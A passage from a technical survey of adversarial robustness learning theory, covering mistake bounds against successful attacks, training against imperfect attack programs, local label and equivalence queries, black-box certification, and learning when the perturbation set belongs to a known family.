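| All labellings of 1,024 points | 1,024 | 1,024 | 5 | 103 |
| Thresholds at every real number | 1 | infinite | no finite number is enough | no finite number is enough |

The open cases are therefore classes whose VC dimension is small compared with lit, and whose threshold dimension is small compared with 2^lit.

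The general bounds appear not to have changed since 2021. Montasser restated both lower bounds in the 2023 thesis. Recent progress, such as the bound of Hanneke and Shaeiri, has mostly concerned the number of examples. In the 2026 paper on bagging, Montasser argues that robust learners that make fewer oracle calls would also improve the methods for unknown perturbations. Fewer runs of robust ERM could lower the upper bounds, since a learner with only an attack oracle has to collect attacks for every run, but the lower bounds would stay the same.

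Another question from 2021 is whether the number of calls could depend on how complicated the perturbation set U is, rather than on the worst possible U. Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, defines such a measure for an online game in which the adversary also picks the original inputs. In each round, the learner sees only an altered input and makes a prediction, and then the adversary reveals the original input and its label. If the learner knows U and some predictor in the class withstands every perturbation, the smallest number of mistakes the learner can guarantee equals a version of the Littlestone dimension that takes U into account.

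On the line, this number can be as high as lit. Suppose the adversary can shift inputs by up to r, and the class is again the 1,024 thresholds. Two inputs 2r apart can both move to their midpoint. The adversary presents that point, waits for the prediction and then reveals whichever original input makes the prediction wrong. By choosing the midpoint so that half the remaining thresholds lie on each side, it can force ten mistakes, even though the learner knows r. Knowing U helps the learner in the earlier construction only because the original inputs there come from a fixed distribution. Ashkezari leaves open what a learner can achieve in the online game when it has an attack oracle but does not know U.

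## What if the attacker is imperfect or changes over time?

Practical attack programs such as PGD are imperfect attack oracles because they can miss perturbations that would fool the predictor. Montasser and colleagues therefore study two models that don't require a perfect oracle. In one, the predictor is already in use and the learner sees the attacks that succeed against it. In the other, the learner trains against a fixed attack program before releasing the predictor.

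### Counting successful attacks

In the online model, each round goes as follows:

1. A labelled example (x, y) arrives from the data distribution.
2. The attacker, who knows U and the current predictor, replaces x with some z in U(x).
3. The predictor labels z. The learner sees z but not x.
4. The learner finds out the correct label y and may change the predictor.

An attack succeeds if the predictor mislabels z. The attacker may be weak, switch methods halfway, or be several people. The learner tries to keep the total number of successful attacks small, however many rounds there are.

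Theorem 8 shows that in the realizable setting the learner can keep this total to at most lit. Some predictor in the class labels every perturbed input z correctly, however the attacker chose it. The perturbed inputs and their correct labels therefore form a valid sequence in the Littlestone game. The best online learner makes at most lit mistakes in that game, and every successful attack is one of those mistakes.

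Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves this. It keeps the members of H that fit every label so far, splits them by the label they give to z, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, only the other group remains, and its dimension is at least one lower than that of the whole set before the split. If it were not, both groups would have the same dimension L as the whole set, and an adversary could start with z and force L + 1 mistakes.

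With 1,024 thresholds, the learner can use the middle one of those still possible, so each successful attack rules out at least half of them. After ten successful attacks, only the robust threshold is left, so the attacker cannot succeed again even with a million attempts.

The algorithm never uses U, so U could change from round to round as long as one predictor withstands every version of it. The proof also doesn't need the original inputs to come from a fixed distribution, so the bound holds in Ashkezari's game, where the adversary picks them. Knowing U can still help a great deal in that game. For example, if the adversary can replace any input with any other, a learner that knows this makes at most one mistake, while lit may be infinite.

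Theorem 8 limits how often attacks succeed but not when. An attacker who has found a weakness can wait a year to use it, so a million failed attempts don't prove that the predictor is robust.

More unaltered data does not remove the problem. By Theorem 9, the threshold construction from the previous section forces at least ½ log₂(k − 1) successful attacks for a class of threshold dimension k, even if the learner knows the data distribution perfectly. For the 1,024 thresholds this is five, half the upper bound. An attacker can force all ten on a deterministic learner that changes its predictor only after a successful attack. The attacker works out the learner's responses in advance and chooses U so that the middle one of the positions still in doubt always has the label the learner doesn't predict. In terms of lit, the general lower bound is again only of order log log lit. Montasser and colleagues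 ask whether extra unaltered examples would reduce the number of successful attacks for some classes.

### When does the online model fit practice?

In the thesis, Montasser suggests that the model suits systems whose operators can detect attacks in hindsight and update the predictor, for example because it runs in the cloud. Updating a filter against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a language model's safety training) is similar. The bound's usefulness depends on how well the operator can detect attacks and update the predictor.

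Suppose the operator notices each successful attack with probability p. Only noticed attacks lead to updates, and there are at most lit of these, so the expected number of successful attacks is at most lit/p. With lit = 10 and p = 0.1, this bound is 100 instead of 10. This assumes that every attack is equally easy to notice. If the operator always misses one kind of attack, the attacker can repeat it indefinitely.

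Slow updates have a similar effect. An attacker who finds an input that works can reuse it until the predictor changes. If the operator updates once a day and the attacker uses each successful input a thousand times a day, 10,000 attacks succeed over ten updates.

Wrong labels are more serious, because a single one can make the bound fail altogether. In the first example on the line, with r = 0.5, all the robust thresholds lie above 4.5. If someone labels the altered input 4.2 as +1 instead of −1, the learner discards every threshold above 4.2, including all the robust ones. Such errors are hard to avoid when the altered input is ambiguous, because the correct label is that of the original input. A person who sees only a figure halfway between a 1 and a 7 may be unable to tell which digit it was originally.

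The bound also requires that some predictor in the class withstands every attack. Suppose the attacker in the two-input problem can move both −3 and 3 to 0. Any label the predictor gives 0 is wrong for one of these inputs, so the attacker can wait for that input and continue to succeed in about half of all rounds indefinitely.

### When no predictor withstands every attack

Montasser and colleagues left the agnostic version of both models open. However, a lemma in their appendix, which they prove for a perfect oracle, gives a partial answer for the online model. It uses a weighted vote over a finite class. Every member starts with weight 1, and in the simplest version, the learner halves the weight of every member that mislabels a successful attack. Since these members held at least half of the total weight, each successful attack reduces the total by at least a quarter. Let K be the number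 of rounds on which the best member of the class is not robust. That member's weight never falls below 2^(−K), so after M successful attacks

$$2^{-K} \le |H|\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le 2.41\,K + 3.48 \ln |H|.$$

For the 1,024 thresholds, the bound is about 2.4K + 24. The proof uses only the attacks that succeed, so the bound also holds for an imperfect attacker. Montasser and colleagues adjust how much weight a member loses, which brings the factor on K close to 2 when K is large. The bound is still useless for the two-input problem, because even the best predictor fails in about half of the rounds.

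Ashkezari avoids the factor of 2 in the 2026 paper, but under stronger assumptions. The regret is the learner's number of mistakes minus K. Let L be the version of the Littlestone dimension that takes U into account. Over T rounds, the best achievable expected regret is between order √(T·L) and order √(T·L·log T). With L = 10, a million rounds and constants set to 1, the upper bound is about 11,750 mistakes beyond K, or just over 1% of the rounds.

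The learner achieves this by running many copies of the algorithm for the realizable setting. There is one copy for every possible list of at most L rounds, and each copy may update only on the rounds in its list. One list contains exactly the rounds a copy should learn from, excluding those on which the best predictor fails, and the copy with that list makes at most K + L mistakes. There are only about T^L lists, so choosing among the copies at random, with more weight on those that have done well, adds regret of order √(T·L·log T).

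This learner must know U and see the original input after every round. The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot predict the learner's random choices, whereas in Montasser and colleagues' model the attacker sees the current predictor before choosing z. Running the same construction with ordinary online learners on the altered inputs alone removes the first two requirements, but lit then replaces L in the upper bound. A later section covers Ashkezari's learner that knows a finite family of candidate sets.

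### Training against one attack program

Many developers would rather find the weaknesses before release. For this case, Montasser and colleagues give the learner an attack program A, which takes a predictor and a labelled example and returns an altered input. The program may use randomness and may miss attacks that exist. The learner tries to make the error against this program small:

$$\mathrm{err}_A(h; D) = \Pr\left[\,h\big(A(h,(x,y))\big) \neq y\,\right].$$

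The probability is taken over both the random example and any randomness in the program. If A always returns a member of U(x), this error is at most the robust risk, and it equals the robust risk if A also finds a misclassified member of U(x) whenever one exists.

Their algorithm adapts the longest-survivor technique, which they credit to a 1986 paper by Gallant:

1. Start with the first predictor of an online learner that makes at most lit mistakes.
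2. Take a new training example and run the program on it against the current predictor.
3. If the attack succeeds, give it to the online learner with its correct label, switch to the learner's new predictor and restart the count of survived attacks.
4. Stop when a predictor has survived (1/ε) ln(lit/δ) attacks in a row, and release that predictor.

A predictor whose error against A is above ε passes a test of k attacks on fresh examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is below e^(−εk). The online learner makes at most lit updates, so at most lit + 1 predictors are tested. The probability that any predictor with error above ε passes is therefore at most (lit + 1)e^(−εk), which is at most δ if k ≥ (1/ε) ln((lit + 1)/δ). Each attack must use a fresh example because the argument requires examples that played no part in choosing the predictor.

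With lit = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the learner stops once a predictor survives about 106 attacks in a row. Theorem 12 gives the number of examples as of order lit · ln(lit/δ)/ε, or about 1,060 if the constant is 1. The calculation above covers eleven predictors and so requires 108 survived attacks in a row. In the worst case, the learner goes through eleven runs of that length, which takes 1,188 examples. The published proof allows for 2,120.

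Theorem 12 assumes only that some predictor in the class has zero error against A, but its proof uses the stronger assumption that some predictor has zero robust risk. Suppose A has a bug and never finds an attack against one particular predictor. That predictor has zero error against A, yet it may mislabel the attacks that A finds against other predictors during training. The online learner could then discard it, and the limit of lit updates would no longer apply.

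### What is the guarantee worth?

A predictor can have low error against one attack program and still have high robust risk. In candidate B from the two-input problem, the adversary can move the input 3 by up to 5. Suppose the attack program tries only moves of length 1. It turns 3 into 2 or 4, and the threshold at 0 labels both correctly. If the online learner starts with this threshold, the threshold survives 106 attacks in a row and the learner releases it. A program that tries longer moves can then turn 3 into −1 and make the threshold mislabel every copy of 3, which is half the data.

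The strength of an attack program also depends on the predictor it attacks. PGD, for example, follows the direction in which the network's loss rises. If the loss is almost flat around the training inputs, PGD may find no useful direction even though successful perturbations are close by. Montasser and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who showed in 2018 that predictors trained to be secure against a specific attack could easily be defeated by others. The longest-survivor method has no protection against this because it accepts the first predictor that the program repeatedly fails to fool, whatever the reason for the failure.

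For similar reasons, a majority vote is less useful here. With a perfect oracle, Montasser and colleagues can learn from a number of examples of order d·d*², up to logarithmic factors, by combining predictors in a vote. The oracle certifies that each predictor is right on all of U(x), and the vote is right wherever most of the predictors are. With an imperfect program, we know only that each predictor withstood the attack aimed at it, and an attack aimed at the vote may be a different input that fools most of them. Montasser and colleagues say that their approach fails in this case and leave open whether some other learner could succeed with a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension.

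They concede that their model suffers from this arms race, but reply that it offers a generic way to turn any new attack into a defence. The learner treats the attack program as a black box, so engineers can plug in a new attack without designing a new training method, which could at least shorten the response time.

The guarantee is stronger if the online learner keeps what it learned from earlier attack programs. The limit of lit successful attacks then applies to all the programs combined, provided that some predictor withstands them all. In the numerical example, the learner would need at most 15 runs of 108 attacks, or 1,620 examples, to handle five programs in succession, compared with 5,940 if it started afresh each time. To stay protected against the old programs, the learner should train against a combined program that tries all the attacks so far and returns one that succeeds.

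However, the defender must first obtain the new attack program, and users are exposed until the updated predictor is ready. This approach also relies on an online learner with a known limit on how many mistakes it makes. Nobody has a practical learner of this kind for large neural networks, and retraining a network on new attacks can undo what it learned from old ones.

### A different attacker at test time

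Montasser and colleagues asked when a predictor trained against one attacker would withstand another. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai and Mahloujifar (2022) address a version of this question in which the learner trains against a "source" threat model and then faces a stronger, unknown "target" threat model. Their bound on the increase in risk depends on the variation of the network's feature extractor, which turns an input into features for the final classification. The variation is the largest difference between the features of any two permitted perturbations of the same input, averaged over inputs.

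They propose adding a penalty on this variation to the training loss, and in their experiments it can improve robustness to unforeseen attacks. During training, though, the learner can measure variation only over the source set, so the penalty can be low even when a perturbation outside that set changes the features sharply.

Another approach assumes a weaker attacker. In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024), the attacker has to prepare the attack before seeing the test inputs. The risk is then the error under the worst single transformation T applied to every input:

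$$\sup_{T} \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,h(T(x)) \neq y\,\right].$$

In the first example on the line, with shifts of up to 2, the threshold at 5 has a robust risk of 0.25. An attacker who chooses a shift for each input can push inputs between 3 and 4 to the right, past the threshold, and inputs between 6 and 7 to the left, past it. An attacker who must choose one shift for all inputs can cause errors in only one of these groups, so the risk falls to 0.125. The single-shift model fits attacks such as a printed patch that fools an image classifier in many scenes, or a fixed string of text added to many different language model prompts. It does not cover attackers who tailor the perturbation to each input, as PGD does.

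## Do other kinds of query work better?

The results so far assume that a perturbation keeps the label of the original input, even if it makes a handwritten 1 look like a 7. In other tasks, a small change can alter the correct label. For example, adding "not" to a film review can turn praise into criticism. Theorists define robustness differently for such tasks, and this changes which queries help a learner.

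### Two definitions of robustness

Let c be the true labelling, and let B_ρ(x) be the ball of all inputs within distance ρ of x. The number ρ is the adversary's budget. Constant-in-the-ball robustness requires a predictor h to give everything in the ball the true label of x. Exact-in-the-ball robustness requires h to match the true labelling at each point of the ball. The corresponding risks are

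$$R^C_\rho(h) = \Pr_{x}\left[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(x)\right], \qquad R^E_\rho(h) = \Pr_{x}\left[\exists z \in B_\rho(x): h(z) \neq c(z)\right].$$

The robust risk of the earlier sections is the constant-in-the-ball version, with U(x) in place of the ball.

Suppose the true label is +1 above 5 and −1 below it, and the adversary can shift inputs by up to 1.5. It can then move both 6.2 and 3.8 to 4.8. The constant-in-the-ball definition requires a shifted input to keep its original label, so a predictor would have to label 4.8 as +1 to be robust at 6.2 and as −1 to be robust at 3.8. No predictor can do both. The exact-in-the-ball definition instead uses the true label of the shifted input, which is −1 at 4.8. Under this definition, the threshold at 5 has zero robust risk however far the adversary can shift inputs, because it labels every point correctly.

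Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, a useless predictor can even have a lower risk than the true labelling. A conjunction labels a string of bits 1 if the string meets every condition on a list, such as "bit 1 is 1 and bit 4 is 0", and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true labelling is a conjunction of three conditions, the inputs are uniformly random strings, and the adversary can flip one bit. One eighth of all strings meet all three conditions, and another three eighths miss exactly one. A single flip can change the true label of any of these strings, so the true labelling has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2. A predictor that always answers 0 has a risk of only 1/8. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* proves that this constant predictor has a lower risk than the true labelling for every conjunction whose conditions all require ones.

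The two definitions are equivalent if the true label never changes within a ball. According to the thesis, this generally holds for photographs of well-separated classes such as boats and dogs, but not for handwritten digits, where a small change can turn a 3 into an 8.

Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, a learner that knows the ball may still not know the labels inside it. The thesis gives an example with two predictors, one that outputs the first bit of a string and one that outputs the second. If these two bits are always equal in the data, no sample can reveal which predictor is the true labelling, but flipping either bit makes them disagree. Whatever label the learner gives the altered string is wrong for one of them, so its robust risk is at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. The thesis extends this to prove that random examples alone are never enough for any class of predictors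 on bit strings, even if the adversary can flip only one bit, unless the class has only one predictor or consists of two that disagree on every input. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, by contrast, a learner that knows U can learn every class of finite VC dimension.

### Asking for the label of a nearby point

The obvious remedy is to ask for the missing labels. In a local membership query, the learner picks a point within distance λ of a training example and receives its true label. The restriction to nearby points stems from a practical problem that Baum and Lang met in 1992, when they let a learning algorithm ask people about handwritten characters it had generated, and many of its queries looked meaningless to the people answering.

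Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, prove that these queries barely help with conjunctions. The inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and the adversary can flip up to ρ bits, where ρ is between 2 and n/4. The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose two separate groups of 2ρ positions. The true labelling is a conjunction that fixes every bit in one of the groups. There are 2^(2ρ) such conjunctions for each group.
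2. A random string satisfies any one of them with probability 2^(−2ρ), so almost every label is 0. A label of 0 rules out only one conjunction per group, namely the one that matches the string's own bits. The same goes for a label query, however far it is from the training data.
3. Draw one conjunction at random from each group. After 2^ρ examples and 2^(ρ−1) label queries, both still fit every answer with probability at least 1/4. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is the true labelling.
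4. The adversary has an easier task. A random string already meets at least half of a conjunction's 2ρ conditions with probability at least 1/2, and the adversary can meet the others by flipping at most ρ bits. The two conjunctions therefore disagree somewhere in the ball around at least 15/32 of all strings.

The learner's expected robust risk is at least 1/4 × 1/2 × 15/32 = 15/256, or about 6%. For strings of 80 bits and a budget of 20, a million examples and half a million label queries are not enough. (With a budget this large, step 3 holds almost always and the same calculation gives a risk of nearly 1/4.)

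The number of examples and queries can stay polynomial in n only if the budget grows no faster than log n. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that the limit is the same without label queries. The lower bound also applies to halfspaces, since every conjunction is a halfspace. It is open whether label queries help when conjunctions can only require positions to be 1. The proof does not cover that case because each group of positions then has only one conjunction.

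### Asking about the whole ball

In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis h and a training point x. The oracle either confirms that h matches the true labelling everywhere in the ball of radius λ around x, or returns a point z in the ball where they differ. This oracle is the exact-in-the-ball counterpart of the perfect attack oracle.

Singletons show how much more this can reveal than a label query. A singleton labels one string 1 and every other string 0. Suppose all the data lie on the string of 100 zeros and the adversary can flip up to five bits. The ball of strings the adversary can reach contains 79,375,495 strings besides the original, and suppose the true singleton labels one of these 1. Each label query tests one string, so a learner that makes a million queries and then guesses has about a 1.3% chance of labeling the whole ball correctly. A larger query radius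 doesn't help, and a smaller one puts some of the candidates out of reach. If a ball contains infinitely many points, as on the real line, no finite number of label queries is enough.

With equivalence queries of radius 5, the learner submits the predictor that labels everything 0. The only possible counterexample is the hidden string, so one query is enough. The search through 79 million strings is still necessary, but the oracle does it instead of the learner.

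The query radius has to match the adversary's budget. Suppose the adversary can flip three bits, the learner can ask only about balls of radius 2, and all the data lie on the string of zeros. The true labelling is one of two conjunctions, one requiring the first three bits to be 1 and the other the first four. Both label every string within two flips of the zeros 0, so no query can distinguish them. But the adversary can produce the string of three ones followed by zeros, where the two conjunctions disagree, so any predictor has a robust risk of 1 under one of them. The same argument works for any class in which two members agree throughout some ball of radius λ but not everywhere. It doesn't apply to parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, because any two of them disagree within one flip of every string.

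If λ = ρ, each query checks exactly the condition that the learner has to satisfy, and learning becomes possible for every distribution. For conjunctions, Gourdeau and colleagues adapt a standard algorithm:

1. Start with all 2n possible conditions, including contradictory pairs such as "bit 1 is 1" and "bit 1 is 0". This hypothesis labels every string 0.
2. For each training example with the label 1, delete the conditions that it violates.
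3. Query the hypothesis on each training point. Whenever a counterexample comes back, delete the conditions that it violates and ask again.

The learner never deletes a condition that belongs to the true conjunction. Every counterexample is therefore a string that the hypothesis wrongly labels 0, and the learner deletes at least one condition in response. Once the hypothesis is correct throughout a ball, later deletions cannot introduce errors there. With m training examples, the learner thus makes at most m + 2n queries.

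For n = 100 and ε = δ = 0.05, about 2,260 examples and 2,460 queries are enough for any distribution and budget. For comparison, the lower bound for label queries at a budget of 25 is about 34 million examples and 17 million queries.

For a general class, the learner can pass each counterexample to an online learner that makes at most lit mistakes. This takes on the order of m × lit queries, where m is the number of examples. m depends on the VC dimension of the exact-in-the-ball robust losses, which may differ from d. In a finite class, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are always enough.

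The thesis adds a lower bound. Let L be the number of mistakes an adversary can force in the Littlestone game when every point it presents, including the centre, must lie in a single ball of radius ρ. Then for some distribution, the learner needs at least (L − 1)/2 counterexamples on average. The general lower bound for the perfect attack oracle was of order log log lit. The new bound is much stronger because labels can vary within a ball, so the whole Littlestone game fits around a single training point.

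In practice, an oracle would have to be approximate. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest simulating an adversary that looks for disagreements with the truth, which makes the method a form of adversarial training. But someone has to supply the true label of each altered input, whereas in ordinary adversarial training a program can check an attack against the label of the training example. And no person could confirm that a hypothesis is right throughout a ball.

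### Halfspaces and bounded precision

For halfspaces on bit strings, with integer weights whose absolute values sum to at most W, the learner makes O(m·W² log n) queries. It uses Winnow, an online algorithm that multiplies or divides its weights after each mistake.

For halfspaces on real-valued inputs with Euclidean balls, on the order of (n³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, but no finite number of queries is enough. The difficulty already appears with thresholds, whose Littlestone dimension is infinite. The conference version of the 2022 paper claimed that a gap between the training inputs and the true boundary would solve the problem. This theorem was later withdrawn and a counterexample given, in which the data lie on −1 and 1, the true threshold is at 0, and the budget is 1.5. Both training inputs are at distance 1 from the threshold, but the ball around each contains 0, so the oracle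 can keep returning counterexamples closer and closer to 0.

Their replacement limits the adversary's precision. An adversary of precision τ can use a point z only if the ball of radius τ around z lies within its reach, and the hypothesis gives the whole ball one label while the truth gives the whole ball a different one. For thresholds between 0 and B, such an adversary can force at most log₂(B/τ) − 1 mistakes, rounded down. With B = 1,024 and τ = 1, the limit is nine mistakes.

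For halfspaces, the learner uses the Perceptron, an online algorithm that corrects its weights by adding or subtracting each misclassified input. If all inputs and perturbations lie within distance B of the origin, it needs at most of order m·B²/τ² queries. With B = 10 and τ = 0.1, that is 10,000 queries per training example. Each additional bit of precision quadruples this bound, while the bound for the earlier ellipsoid learner grows only linearly with the number of bits.

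The guarantee covers only attackers with the same limit, so an attacker with finer control may still find errors close to the boundary. For parity functions, the limit removes the problem, since an adversary on bit strings with τ = 1 can never return a counterexample.

### Querying the predictor

A company that buys a classifier may know which perturbations it is worried about but not how the classifier was trained. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, ask whether the company could measure the classifier's robustness only by submitting inputs and reading the labels. They use the constant-in-the-ball definition and assume that U is known.

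A certifier is an algorithm that receives random examples and can query a predictor h for its label on any input. A class is certifiable with respect to U if some certifier estimates the robust risk of h to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every h in the class. The numbers of examples and queries may depend only on ε and δ.

Halfspaces in the plane are certifiable if U(x) is a diamond, the set of points within distance 1 of x in the ℓ1 norm. If a line separates any part of the diamond from x, it also separates at least one of the four corners. The certifier therefore needs only five queries per example, one for x and one for each corner. For ε = δ = 0.05, about 740 examples and 3,700 queries are enough.

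Ashtiani and colleagues show that certification is impossible with discs instead of diamonds, because a line can cut off an arbitrarily thin sliver of a disc. Suppose all the data lie at the centre of one disc. A deterministic certifier with a limited number of queries can ask about only finitely many points, even across all possible sequences of answers, so some tangent to the disc avoids them all. Moving the decision boundary from just outside this tangent to just inside it changes the robust risk from 0 to 1 but leaves every answer the same. Their proof covers only deterministic certifiers, but choosing the tangent at random extends this argument to randomized ones.

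It helps to let the certifier's estimate fall anywhere between the robust risk for discs of radius 1 and the robust risk for discs of radius 1 + γ, give or take ε. The certifier can then query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. For γ = 0.01, 23 corners are enough. But this doesn't work for singletons in the plane, which label one point 1 and everything else 0, because after any finite number of queries the point labelled 1 could still be inside the small disc or outside the large one. Label queries to a predictor fail here for the same reason as label queries about the truth.

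### From certification to learning

Ashtiani and colleagues also consider a margin oracle, which takes a predictor h and returns the probability that a random input has a permitted perturbation that h labels differently from the input itself. In the realizable setting, a learner that doesn't know U can use this oracle to learn any class of finite VC dimension d. The learner draws on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, and keeps the members of the class that label them all correctly. With high probability, these all have an ordinary error of at most ε. The learner then outputs any of them for which the oracle returns 0.

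This learner is proper, so the oracle overcomes the 2019 impossibility result. However, the oracle's answers must be exact. Someone who can test whether an input is vulnerable could estimate those answers from unlabelled data, but a finite sample is guaranteed to be enough only if the sets of vulnerable inputs, one for each predictor, have finite VC dimension, which they do not in the 2019 counterexample.

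Margins are not enough in the agnostic setting, even if the learner also knows every predictor's exact error rate. In an example with seven inputs, two predictors each have an error rate of 1/3 and a margin probability of 1/3. One has a robust risk of 1/3 because its mistakes and its vulnerable inputs coincide, while the other has a robust risk of 1/2 because they only partly overlap. A second distribution swaps the two risks without changing any error rate or margin probability.

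The last kind of access in the paper is an adversary that can attack with few queries. It receives a set of inputs and can query h for labels. It is perfect if it finds a successful perturbation for every input that has one, proper if it only queries permitted perturbations, and efficient if the number of queries is at most proportional to the number of inputs. An adversary that checks the corners of the diamond meets all three conditions.

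A learner can use such an adversary without any other knowledge of U. In the realizable setting, some predictor in the class gives every permitted perturbation of each training example x the correct label y. The learner can therefore run the adversary on each example, answer y to every query, and add the queried points to the sample with that label. Any predictor in the class that fits the enlarged sample would give the adversary the same answers as a robust predictor, so the adversary would find no perturbation that it misclassifies. Because a perfect adversary finds such a perturbation whenever one exists, the predictor is robust on the training examples. Ordinary ERM on the enlarged sample therefore achieves robust ERM on the original one.

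The resulting bound on the number of examples is of order

$$t \log^2 t, \qquad \text{where } t = d/\varepsilon^2.$$

It requires a properly compressible class, meaning that a small part of any labelled sample is enough to reconstruct a member of the class that fits the whole sample. In 2020 it improved on bounds that involved d*. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound is now better and needs no efficient adversary, but their learner needs robust ERM and outputs a majority vote, while this learner outputs a member of the class.

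Ashtiani and colleagues also infer from the result that if a properly compressible class is hard to learn robustly, successful attacks on it must be hard to find with label queries. They suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may therefore matter less against attackers with limited queries. This argument does not cover attackers who can inspect the model. PGD, for example, uses the network's gradients, which provide far more information than its labels.

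| Query | What it reveals | Who could answer it | What it makes learnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local membership query | The true label of one point near a training example | A person, if the altered input still makes sense | For conjunctions on uniform data, no larger a budget than examples alone, up to constant factors |
| Local equivalence query, λ < ρ | Whether a hypothesis is right throughout part of the adversary's ball, or a counterexample | An attack program together with a person who labels what it finds, but only approximately | Not conjunctions or halfspaces, if the distribution is arbitrary |
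| Local equivalence query, λ = ρ | The same for the whole ball | As above | Conjunctions with m + 2n queries; real-valued halfspaces if the adversary's precision is bounded |
| Label query to the predictor | The predictor's label for one input | Anyone who can use the model | Nothing directly, but it can certify halfspaces for diamonds, and for discs with some tolerance |
| Margin oracle | How often a predictor's label can change under a permitted perturbation | Approximately, someone with a reliable attack and plenty of unlabelled data | Every class of finite VC dimension, in the realizable setting |
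| Query-efficient adversary | A few perturbations per example that settle whether a predictor is robust there | A developer who knows the shape of U well enough to pick them | Properly compressible classes, in the realizable setting |

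## What if the perturbation set belongs to a known family?

A developer who cannot write down the perturbation set U usually still knows something about it. They may know, for example, that attackers can shift a photograph sideways, without knowing by how many pixels. Lechner and colleagues model this partial knowledge by giving the learner a family of candidate sets that contains the true one. As the earlier example showed, even a family of two can be impossible to learn from examples alone. The difficulty depends less on the number of candidates than on how they compare.

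### When is one set more demanding than another?

Lechner and colleagues compare perturbation sets using the predictors in the class H. A predictor h is vulnerable at x under U if U(x) contains an input that h labels differently from x. A set U₂ is at least as demanding as U₁ if every predictor in H is vulnerable under U₂ wherever it is vulnerable under U₁. The family is totally ordered if, for any two of its members, one is at least as demanding as the other.

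Balls of unknown radius are the standard example, since a larger ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre. The radius may vary between inputs, as long as one of any two candidates has a radius at least as large as the other's at every input.

One perturbation set can be at least as demanding as another without containing it. Suppose the adversary can move x only to x + 1 under U₁, and only to x + 2 under U₂. Neither set contains the other, but a threshold that separates x from x + 1 also separates x from x + 2, so U₂ is at least as demanding for thresholds. This is no longer true if H includes a predictor that gives x and x + 2 one label and x + 1 the other. Left and right shifts are not comparable even for thresholds, because a threshold just to the right of x is vulnerable at x only to right shifts.

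### Fitting the most demanding set

If the family is ordered and the problem is realizable, the learner needs only labelled examples. It finds the most demanding perturbation set in the family for which some predictor in H has zero robust loss on the sample, then outputs such a predictor. We call this predictor the maximal fit.

The learner never identifies the true set, but it doesn't need to. Some predictor in H is robust to the true set on the sample, so the learner's chosen set is at least as demanding as the true one. The maximal fit labels every training input correctly and is not vulnerable at any of them under the chosen set. By the definition of the order, it is not vulnerable at any of them under the true set either.

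In the earlier example on the line, the training points were 1 and 3.8 with the label −1, and 6.4 and 9 with the label +1. If the learner knows that the adversary can shift inputs by up to some r between 0 and 1, it fits the sample against shifts of up to 1 and can choose any threshold above 4.8 and up to 5.4. If r is really 0.5, any threshold above 4.3 and up to 5.9 withstands the adversary on the sample, and this range includes every threshold the learner could have chosen.

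A most demanding set does not always exist. If r can be any positive number, some threshold withstands every r below 1.3, but none withstands r = 1.3, because that threshold would have to lie both above 5.1 and at or below 5.1. Lechner and colleagues solve this by taking the union of all the candidate sets that fit. In the example, the union contains every input less than 1.3 away from x, and the threshold at 5.1 withstands it. In general, H may contain no predictor that withstands the union, so they enlarge H with limits of predictors that withstand more and more demanding sets. On any finite collection of points, each limit agrees with some member of H, so the enlarged class has the same VC dimension d.

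A single maximal fit can still fail on new inputs, just as robust ERM can fail when U is known. The learner in Theorem 1 therefore follows the improper learner of 2019 and combines many predictors in a vote, but computes a maximal fit wherever the original learner ran robust ERM. Different subsets of the sample may lead to different chosen sets. This does no harm, because a subset imposes fewer constraints than the whole sample, so its chosen set is at least as demanding as the one for the whole sample. Theorem 1 states that every class of finite VC dimension d is learnable in this way with a number of examples of order

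$$\frac{d \cdot 2^d \cdot \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The factor 2^d comes from the dual VC dimension d*, which determines the size of the vote. For d = 20, the factor is about a million.

The 2026 results on bagging appear to remove this factor. Montasser proves that a majority vote of robust ERMs on random resamples needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, for any perturbation set and any deterministic procedure that performs robust ERM. On every resample, the maximal fit has zero robust error for the true set, so it is a robust ERM for that set even though the learner does not know which set it is. If the learner breaks ties by a fixed rule, the procedure is also deterministic, so bagging maximal fits should achieve the same bound for any ordered family. This conclusion is inferred from the two theorems and has not been published. If it is correct, not knowing which member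 of an ordered family is the true one increases the worst-case number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

The extra computation is modest when the family is finite. If b bits are enough to specify a candidate, a binary search over the family finds the maximal fit using on the order of b runs of robust ERM.

The method is fragile when the data contain errors. Suppose the sample also includes the input 6.2 with the wrong label, −1. The limit on the shifts that a threshold can withstand then falls from 1.3 to 0.1, and the learner outputs the threshold at 6.3. If r is 0.5, the adversary can push every input from 6 to 6.8 below this threshold, so the threshold's robust risk is 0.1 instead of zero. If the sample also had a correctly labeled example at 6.1, no threshold would fit it, whereas robust ERM for a known r would accept an error and still output a threshold.

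### Why examples are not enough without realizability

Lechner and colleagues prove in their Observation 1 that the agnostic case is impossible from examples alone, even for an ordered family of two sets and a class of two predictors. Their example has three inputs, which we can call left, middle and right. A quarter of the data lie on the left input with the label 1, and three quarters on the right input with the label 0. Both predictors in the class label these two inputs correctly, but they disagree about the middle one. The candidates are:

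- **Smaller set:** the adversary can move the left input to the middle.
- **Larger set:** the adversary can move both the left and the right input to the middle.

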